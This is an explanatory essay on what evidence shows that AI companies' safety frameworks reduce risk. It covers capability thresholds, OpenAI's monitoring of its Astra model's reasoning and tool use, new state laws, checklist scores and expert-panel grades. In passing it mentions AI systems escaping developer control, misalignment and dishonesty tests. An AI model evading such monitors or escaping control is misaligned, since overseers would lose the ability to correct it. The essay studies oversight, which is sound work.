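# What counts as evidence that an AI safety framework works

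## What a safety framework is and what it would mean for one to work

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that develops advanced AI models sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from them. These are mostly catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. California now requires large developers to have one, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Regulators, auditors and investors therefore need to know whether a given framework reduces risk or only describes an intention to reduce it.

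### What the documents contain

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) divides the typical framework into four parts. Under risk identification, the company describes how its models could lead to a catastrophe. Under risk assessment, it explains how it will gather evidence about what a model can do, mostly through tests known as evaluations. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards: refusal training, filters, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it). Risk governance covers how the company plans to follow and maintain the framework.

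The capability threshold connects these parts. It is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop, so the protections required depend on what the model can do.

Safety frameworks differ in what they include. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Nine define capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. The frameworks also cover different risks. Google DeepMind's extends to harmful manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers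 did not intend), while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

A case from August 2026 shows how a threshold works in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, with no human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

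On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It began tightening security for the model, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also placed monitors on everything Astra did as an agent, in training and testing. The monitors check Astra's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts the model.

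OpenAI acted here without proof that Astra had the capability, because it could not rule it out. This rule is cautious but leaves much to judgment. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves even more room for interpretation. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. On 9 November the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short of the threshold. The next day it stated in an amended share prospectus that it had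 met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its reasoning, which relied on what Anthropic expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Whether a safeguard starts on time depends both on how the threshold is worded and on how a few people inside the company read ambiguous evidence.

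### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

A promise to stop was a central part of the original idea. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, but it has since weakened that commitment. By July 2026 the framework had reached version 3.4, its ninth version in under three years (Anthropic, 2026), so anyone who asks whether it works has to specify which version they mean.

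Legislators have built on these documents. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, and a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). One criterion, which METR reproduces, is that the company define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. If its model reaches every tier, the company must therefore add another.

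California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise vaguely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits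 of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence belongs beside these laws, although it creates no legal duty. President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these is a published framework. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord may still matter to frameworks, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the company's own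 framework is the obvious candidate. On 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

### What "works" means

A framework works if expected harm is lower with it than it would have been without it. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. The situation without the framework is the counterfactual, and the framework's effect is the difference between the two:

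effect = expected harm without the framework − expected harm with it

Alaga and colleagues use a different standard. They define effectiveness as the degree to which a framework would, if the company adhered to it, keep risks to an acceptable level. A framework can meet the comparative standard and fail this absolute one if it cuts a large risk by a third but still leaves far more than anyone would accept. Or the risk might be acceptable for reasons unrelated to the framework. As Alaga and colleagues acknowledge, there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, and each developer sets its own. The comparative standard doesn't require a definition of acceptable risk, but it relies on a comparison with a world in which the company had no framework, which nobody can observe.

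Much of the available evidence concerns questions that are easier to answer than whether a framework works, such as whether it is well written or whether the company follows it (adherence). Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 34%. They caution that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. Even if a company carries out every evaluation on schedule and installs every filter it promised, the filters may still fail against a patient attacker.

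The claim that the company's models are currently safe is perhaps the easiest to mistake for a claim that the framework works, since the purpose of a framework is to keep models safe. Stelling and colleagues note that companies can argue that a model is safe because of inability, meaning that it lacks the dangerous capability. If that is the reason, the model would have been equally harmless without the framework, and its safety now is a poor guide to what will happen once a successor acquires the capability.

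A framework can also do harm. Alaga and colleagues warn that commitments backed by weak evidence may create a false sense of security. A regulator that trusts such a framework might leave a gap it would otherwise have closed.

Whether a framework works also depends on whether we count the harm from one developer's models or from all developers' models. Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February 2026 because, if one developer paused to install safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. By that reasoning, a framework could lower the risk from one company's models but raise the total risk. By contrast, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make overall risk lower than if the company did not exist, because competitors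 copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports this with the company's experience in recruitment. New employees told the firms they had turned down which practice had persuaded them to join Anthropic, and those firms then took an interest in it.

That claim has the right counterfactual form, but it is about the company rather than its framework. Anthropic could have reduced the risk from AI through its research while its framework added nothing. It could also have a useful framework and still do harm overall by speeding up the competition. An evaluator has to decide first whether to assess the risk from one company's models or the risk from AI as a whole. The calculation below covers only the risk from one company's models.

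### The chain from text to harm

A framework prevents harm only if its text covers the risk, the company then does what the text requires, and the safeguards stop the threats they encounter. The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how these conditions combine.

Suppose the text covers 80% of the risk from a company's models. The company follows it 70% of the time, and its safeguards stop half of what they meet. The share of the risk removed is then

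0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.28

or 28%. Each link looks respectable taken alone, and yet almost three quarters of the risk remains.

Now suppose that the company would have done 60% of this anyway, because its customers wanted it, or its insurers, or its own engineers. Only the other 40% is the framework's own effect: 0.28 × 0.40 = 0.112, or about 11% of the original risk. (As a share of the harm that would have occurred in the counterfactual, which is already lower because of what the company would have done regardless, the figure is about 13%.)

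The same arithmetic gives some idea of which improvements would help most. The table shows the effect of perfecting one link at a time while leaving the others unchanged. It also assumes that the company would still have done 60% of the work unprompted.

| Invented case | Risk removed | Framework's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 28% | 11% |
| The text covers all of the risk | 35% | 14% |
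| The company always follows the text | 40% | 16% |
| The safeguards stop all they meet | 56% | 22% |

Perfecting the text, the part outsiders can read and criticize, raises the total only from 28% to 35%. The safeguards limit the total most because they are the weakest factor in the product, though other numbers would change the ranking. A framework that covers a tenth of the risk can remove at most a tenth, however well the company performs.

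The multiplication also requires each percentage to refer to the risk left after the previous link, and evaluators seldom measure it that way. Suppose half of the covered risk falls under easy commitments, such as filters, which the company always keeps and which stop 30% of what they meet. The other half falls under demanding commitments, such as isolating models during training, which would stop 70% but which the company keeps only 40% of the time. Average adherence is still 70% and the average safeguard still stops 50%, so these averages would not reveal that the framework removes 23% of the risk rather than 28%. The result is lower because the company more often neglects the measures that work best.

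Some failures fit none of the three links neatly. A company may run its evaluations as promised and still underestimate the model, so that a safeguard never switches on. It seems best to count that as a safeguard that stopped nothing. Attackers who meet a filter on one route may also switch to a route that the text does not cover, which changes the form of the harm without reducing it. The first number in the chain, the share of the total that the text covers, is the hardest to estimate. A company cannot say what that share is if it does not look for previously unknown risks, and most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to do so.

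Even when the events are public, it is hard to estimate how much a company would have done without its framework. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The slowdown looks like the result of a safety framework, but only one of the two developments OpenAI named as reasons for it was the evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. The other was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which Astra had played no part.

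Some of the measures can be attributed to either the incident or the threshold. Immediately after the incident, and not because of the threshold, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The company does tie one requirement, monitoring all of Astra's tool use, to its 7 August finding, which is better evidence that the framework had an effect. OpenAI puts the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and a company is less likely to take on a large burden unprompted than a small one. Even so, a developer that had just had a security incident might well have watched its most capable hacking model closely without a framework. The public record does not show how much each cause contributed to the pause in training.

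The laws also complicate the comparison. Where SB 53 applies, a large developer must now have a framework, so the realistic counterfactual is the weakest framework the law allows. Compared with that, a framework that meets only the legal minimum has no effect of its own, although the law may have one.

### How much a finding should count

Since nobody can observe the effect directly, an evaluator has to infer it from findings such as a good grade, a clean audit or a successful test. The strength of any such finding depends on its likelihood ratio: the probability of the finding if the framework works, divided by its probability if the framework does not. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind. To use the ratio, the evaluator states a prior view as odds and multiplies:

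odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

Almost any safety framework has some tiny effect, so we need to define how large an effect counts as working. We could require, for example, that the framework remove at least a tenth of the risk.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a framework has a 50% chance of working, and a panel of readers then gives it a good grade. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that a framework that works would get a good grade with probability 0.8, and one that does not would get it with probability 0.6. The second figure is high because a company can write well about safeguards that fail. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so the good grade moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:3 and raises the probability that the framework works from 50% to 57%.

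Another kind of evidence is a test in which skilled attackers try to get past the safeguards. If a company would pass with probability 0.7 when its framework works and 0.2 when it doesn't, the ratio is 3.5, and passing raises the probability that the framework works to 78%. The test is stronger evidence than a good grade because companies whose frameworks don't work seldom pass it, even though a working framework is somewhat less likely to pass the test (0.7) than to earn a good grade (0.8). Alaga and colleagues likewise rank expert opinion below empirical evidence and regard even a consensus of experts as only weak evidence of effectiveness.

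Bad results are also evidence. With the same numbers, a failed test lowers the probability that the framework works from 50% to 27%, and a poor grade lowers it to 33%. The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who gives the framework a 10% chance of working should move to 28% after the successful test, but only to 13% after the good grade.

However, 0.2 may be too low an estimate of the probability that a company would pass the test if its framework didn't work. A test of safeguards measures a surrogate for harm, and it bears on only one link in the chain. A company that would have built the same safeguards anyway will pass even though its framework has achieved nothing, and the estimate has to include that possibility. The more a company would have done without the framework, the closer the two probabilities are and the less evidence a successful test provides about the framework,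 even if it provides strong evidence about the safeguards.

An evaluator can combine several findings by multiplying their ratios, provided the findings are independent given whether the framework works. The good grade and the successful test together would give a ratio of 4.67 and a probability of 82%. Ten good grades from ten readers would raise the probability from 50% to 95% if the grades were independent in this sense. But the readers are all responding to the same document, so their grades may not be. If the other nine would always give a good grade when the first did, their grades add nothing, and the probability stays at 57%.

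## Appraising the written policy with a checklist

An evaluator can start with the policy's text, since companies publish it. Medicine has long faced a similar task with clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a condition. A hospital choosing between two guidelines seldom has a trial comparing patients treated under each, but it can examine how the writers arrived at their recommendations. The usual tool is AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation), a fixed list of criteria with a scoring rule, which Melissa Brouwers and colleagues published in 2010.

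### AGREE II, the instrument for clinical guidelines

AGREE II has 23 items in six domains. The last column of the table gives the nearest counterpart in an AI safety framework.

| Domain | Items | What appraisers look for | Counterpart in a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | A stated aim, health question and patient group | Which models and risks the company covers |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | Input from the relevant professions and from patients | Input from outside experts |
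| Rigour of development | 8 | A systematic search for evidence, and a link from the evidence to each recommendation | Reasons and evidence for each threshold and safeguard |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific, unambiguous recommendations | Commitments that name an action and a trigger |
| Applicability | 4 | Barriers, costs and criteria for monitoring use | Staff, budget and checks on adherence |
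| Editorial independence | 2 | Freedom from the influence of funders and competing interests | Decisions that commercial interests do not control |

Every appraiser rates each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a formula turns the points for a domain into a percentage:

scaled score = (points obtained − minimum possible) / (maximum possible − minimum possible)

Suppose four appraisers rate the eight items on rigour and award 150 points in total. The minimum is 4 × 8 × 1 = 32 and the maximum is 4 × 8 × 7 = 224, so the score is (150 − 32) / (224 − 32) = 118 / 192, or 61%. If the formula did not subtract the minimum, a guideline with the lowest mark on every item would still score 14%.

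The same 61% can result from very different opinions. All four appraisers might have given marks of 4 or 5, or two might have given 7 on every item while the other two averaged 2.4. An evaluator therefore also needs the inter-rater agreement, which is how closely independent raters' scores match. Brouwers and colleagues found it satisfactory when they developed the instrument, although people who write guidelines gave lower ratings than clinicians and policymakers. The team recommends at least two appraisers and preferably four.

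They also tested whether appraisers can tell good text from bad. For 21 of the 23 items, they wrote one strong and one weak excerpt, and 30 people rated them. The strong excerpts scored higher on every item, and significantly higher on 18, so appraisers can evidently recognize a well-made document. The test did not measure whether patients do better under one, and in 2010 the developers acknowledged that no data connected particular scores with clinical outcomes. They set no pass mark and advise against adding the six domain scores into a total.

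A high checklist score does not guarantee that experts will accept the recommendations. In *Rigorous Development Does Not Ensure That Guidelines Are Acceptable to a Panel of Knowledgeable Providers*, Nuckols and colleagues (2008) asked a panel of clinicians to assess five guidelines on musculoskeletal disorders that had scored well on the original AGREE instrument. The panel judged four of them only moderately comprehensive and valid, and the fifth invalid overall.

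A team led by Brouwers later added a companion instrument, AGREE-REX, because a careful process can still produce recommendations that are wrong for the patients or impossible to carry out. Appraisers use its nine items to judge whether the recommendations fit the evidence and the patients, whose values they reflect, and whether clinicians could implement them. This is closer to what matters than appraising the process, but it is still a judgment about a document.

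### From a rubric to 65 criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) was an early attempt to build such an instrument for AI. It has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Two criteria concern effectiveness, and the other five concern adherence and assurance, where assurance means roughly whether outsiders can confirm what the company does. Graders mark the framework on each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), depending on how fully it satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is in proportion to the stakes.

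The first criterion, credibility, assesses similar qualities to AGREE-REX. Graders look for a clear causal pathway from the threat models, thresholds and tests to an acceptable level of risk, and for empirical evidence that supports the pathway. A company gets no credit here just for matching its industry's best practice. According to the rubric's explanation, the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. The second criterion, robustness, covers safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests of the framework itself and regular revision.

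These are good questions, but answering them takes a lot of judgment. Alaga and colleagues warn that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to distinguish six grades, and that the criteria are weighted equally although they are unlikely to be equally important. They proposed the rubric but did not grade any company with it.

Stelling and colleagues, at the French nonprofit SaferAI, have since scored real frameworks against a much more detailed set of 65 criteria. Semafor covered an early release of the scores under the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper that adapts risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a checklist of what a framework should contain. The researchers looked for matching passages in each framework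 and ignored everything else the company had published, such as research papers and reports on individual models.

The researchers then chose one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 50% if it covers the subject in a structured way but leaves important gaps. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be, and gave the four dimensions (risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance) equal weight in the total.

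One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions, and another did it for the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. The resulting consensus doesn't show how closely several people would have agreed if they had scored separately, as AGREE II appraisers do. The study partly makes up for this by publishing the quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check any score.

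| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, the Emirati company G42 third with 24%, and Cohere last with 8%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. G42 may well deserve its place, but a company will also do better on a checklist if it gets help from people who think in the checklist's terms.

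The peer ceiling is the score a framework would get if it combined the best that any company has written on each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, which suggests that most companies could promise far more by adopting what their peers have already written. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where other industries have used risk committees and internal audits for decades. The ceiling is lowest in risk analysis, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

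The figure is probably a little too high, because taking the best of twelve scores favours scores that are too generous by mistake. It also combines promises that may not be equally reliable. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may be under less pressure to carry out what they write.

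The study's 34% grade is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI, version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026, so the grade does not apply to the policy now in force.

### One criterion, from quotation to score

Criterion 2.1.1.1 concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. To satisfy the checklist, a company must state a tolerance for every kind of risk it covers. It may do so in words, for example by describing a scenario.

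For each of its risk areas, Meta names catastrophic outcomes that it must strive to prevent, such as "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for this. xAI was more exact, specifying more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it got only 50% because it set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and got 10%.

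Meta scores 22% for risk tolerance as a whole, well below its 75% on the one criterion but still the highest of the twelve companies. Another criterion requires a tolerance to combine severity with probability, for instance a chance below 1% a year of more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10% on that. Nearly all scored zero on whether they sought outside guidance on their tolerance or justified departing from industry norms. Meta's low mark seems fair, because Meta says which outcomes it wants to prevent but not how large a chance of them it would accept, and every release carries some chance.

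A framework can set exact thresholds without explaining why meeting them would be safe. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared several frameworks with the requirements of the EU's Code of Practice. xAI had set two numerical thresholds: its model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. An outsider could check both, but the institute found that xAI had tied neither to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard. A reader therefore cannot tell why one answer in twenty would be safe, especially since an attacker who can rephrase a question twenty times may need only one answer.

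### What the text permits

A checklist records whether a commitment is present. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how firmly each clause binds decision-makers. It uses affordance analysis, a method from the study of how objects make some actions easy and others hard. The paper sorts clauses by whether they allow, encourage, request, demand, discourage or refuse an action, and only a demand or a refusal leaves decision-makers no choice.

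One appraisal applied a checklist to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. It compared the framework's coverage with 24 categories of AI risk from an MIT repository and found that OpenAI had given no priority to evaluating 21 of them. Many of the 21, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm, are not the kind of catastrophe that companies write these frameworks to address, so the count is a less serious criticism than it appears.

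Their reading of who decides is more useful. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designee, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework and "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". A board committee oversees these decisions.

Stelling and colleagues scored the same passages and gave OpenAI 90% for having the advisory group and 90% for the board committee. They also noticed the power to bypass the group, but recorded it under a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, where OpenAI got 50%. A weighted average counts these three scores separately, but in a dispute the bypass clause could make the advisory group irrelevant, leaving only the board committee between the chief executive and a release.

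Coggins and colleagues go further and conclude that the framework requires nothing. They reason partly from the leadership's powers and partly from the fact that the framework is materially just a PDF file. The second reason would apply equally to any company's framework, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about whether this one works.

SB 53 has come into force since they wrote, so a company may now be fined for failing to meet some of what they classed as requests. But the law does little to constrain a chief executive when a clause in the framework leaves the choice to them, because overruling the advisers then complies with the framework.

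A company that is permitted to ignore advice may still follow it. OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The affordance analysis shows what else the company could have done without breaking its commitments.

### From a score to a reduction in risk

Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether companies made commitments, not how good those commitments were. A company can score well for clearly defined capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It can promise an external audit, then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find anything. The researchers also took every document at face value, so they may have underrated companies that do more than they write and overrated those that do less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some support to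 the worry about overrating. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" after finding that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public in ways that did not match their companies' conduct.

Other appraisal instruments have similar limits. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for AI laws and policies. It measures which goals a text emphasizes, such as safety or national security, and they state that it does not measure effectiveness. They also warn that if a commercial language model does the scoring, the results vary with the prompt and the model, and the values behind them are rarely visible.

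A framework's score depends on the checklist, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that the framework covers 34% of the risk. Anthropic scored 82% on an earlier checklist, in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, which used different documents and criteria.

The total also combines its parts in the wrong way for that purpose. A framework that fails at one link in the chain fails altogether, but SaferAI averages its four dimensions. A framework that scored 60% on identification, analysis and governance and zero on treatment would average 45%, higher than any company in the study, although it would promise no safeguards. In the actual results, xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored 5% for treatment and NVIDIA 14%. An evaluator who saw only the totals would miss the difference that matters most, which is a good reason to keep the domain scores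 separate, as AGREE II's developers do.

The criteria may also be the wrong ones. SaferAI borrowed them from industries that learned over decades which practices prevent accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus for frontier AI, and reports that emerging practices often conflict with established risk management. Where they conflict, a low score might mean that a company is careless or that the old practice doesn't suit the new technology, and a reader can't tell which from the checklist.

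#### Raising the score without changing anything else

Because the researchers scored only the written text, a company could raise its score by rewriting its policy. It could replace "may" with "will" wherever it describes something it already does, give an existing executive the title of risk officer, or describe security measures that have been in place for years. Amazon got the highest score for protecting its models against theft, 74%, after describing its security infrastructure in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. Those measures may be excellent, but a rival with identical security and one vague sentence about it would have scored close to zero.

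A company could raise its score substantially by documenting what it already does. Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 12% on the four dimensions, for a total of about 20%. If it already had governance arrangements as good as those Anthropic describes, and documented them as fully, its governance score would rise from 12% to 49% and its total to (22 + 21 + 27 + 49) / 4, or about 30%. It would move from fifth place to third without any change in how dangerous its models are.

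Changes in wording can also lower a framework's score. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, and the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The framework's score for advice and challenge fell, although the councils may have continued to meet. xAI's framework also scored lower after its August 2025 revision dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout.

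A weaker text can still be informative, depending on what the company removed and when. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version omitted. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. This is the pattern one would expect if xAI had removed the thresholds to avoid them, though it doesn't prove that was the reason. An evaluator can find this pattern only by comparing versions.

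The fines under SB 53 have made it slightly more expensive for a company to rewrite its policy. A firm commitment made since January 2026 is therefore somewhat better evidence of intent than the same commitment made in 2025, at least from a company the law covers.

#### Why a clear text matters all the same

The best argument for checklists is that they expose promises too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies define their thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. Without such a standard, if testers get past the safeguards in 3% of attempts, the company can call the result either a success or a failure.

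We can again use invented numbers to illustrate how a framework's wording affects later evidence. Suppose an auditor examines whether a company takes the precautions that its framework describes. If the text is specific, a company that takes them passes with probability 0.9 and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 3, and a pass raises the probability that the company is taking the precautions from 50% to 75%. If the text is full of phrases such as "as appropriate", the auditor can hardly ever establish a breach, and the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90. The ratio is then 1.06, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. A poor text can therefore make an expensive audit almost worthless, even though a good text is itself little direct evidence about risk.

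Clear wording may also affect what happens inside the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recalls hoping that the policy would act as "an internal forcing function" and compel the company to treat important safeguards as requirements for launching and training models. That could work only where the requirements were specific enough for an engineer to cite when arguing against a deadline. Anthropic deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would reach them. This was reasonable given how little anyone knew, but it meant the policy put the least pressure on the company at the levels where models would be most dangerous.

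Some argue that clear commitments can be too rigid and distort a company's assessment of risk, because staff attend to the wording of an old rule instead of the current threat. A clearly stated number can also protect nobody, as xAI's one answer in twenty shows.

The individual entries are more useful than the total for judging a framework, especially those that name an action, a trigger and a date. Anthropic scored 100% on evaluation frequency because version 2.2 of its policy set the interval in both time and added computing power. Naver, a South Korean company that scored only 10% overall, got 90% on the same criterion for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. An auditor could check either promise against the company's records in an afternoon.

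## Having an expert panel grade the companies

SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks. A panel of experts can also consider evidence such as how a company tests its models, how it treats whistleblowers and what harm its products have done. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since 2024, uses such a panel. Its fourth edition appeared in July 2026 and grades nine companies.

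### From evidence to grade

The institute's staff chose the companies mainly for how capable their models were, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They collected public evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. They also sent every company a survey about matters companies seldom disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

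The indicators fall into six domains. Seven reviewers, mostly academics, read the evidence for the domains closest to their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain, using a description of each letter. For current harms, a B meant rare moderate failures with serious harms well controlled, and a D meant frequent failures with serious harms poorly controlled. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

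The institute then converted the letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Has published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
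| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The overall numbers are more reliable than the overall letters. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in its tables but a C+ in its text. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the tables probably show a C because the institute usually rounds down. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published in December 2025, gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+. Someone who compared only the letters would think that OpenAI had slipped a grade, when its score had fallen by 0.03.

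### What the averages hide

Safety frameworks account for only a sixth of the overall score, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to how good a company's framework is. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both rank above xAI even though neither has published a framework. xAI ranks lower mainly because it got an F on current harms. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to mass-produce sexual images of children.

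Even the grade for frameworks is based partly on things other than the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud earned their D- by signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

The result also depends on giving every domain the same weight. Existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is the industry's weakest domain, and no company got more than a D+. Some readers will think it deserves far more than a sixth of the weight. The table shows how two companies score if existential safety counts for half and the other five domains share the rest equally.

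| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Current harms | 9 | B- (2.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- (2.7) | C- (1.7) |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ (1.3) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B (3.0) | D+ (1.3) |
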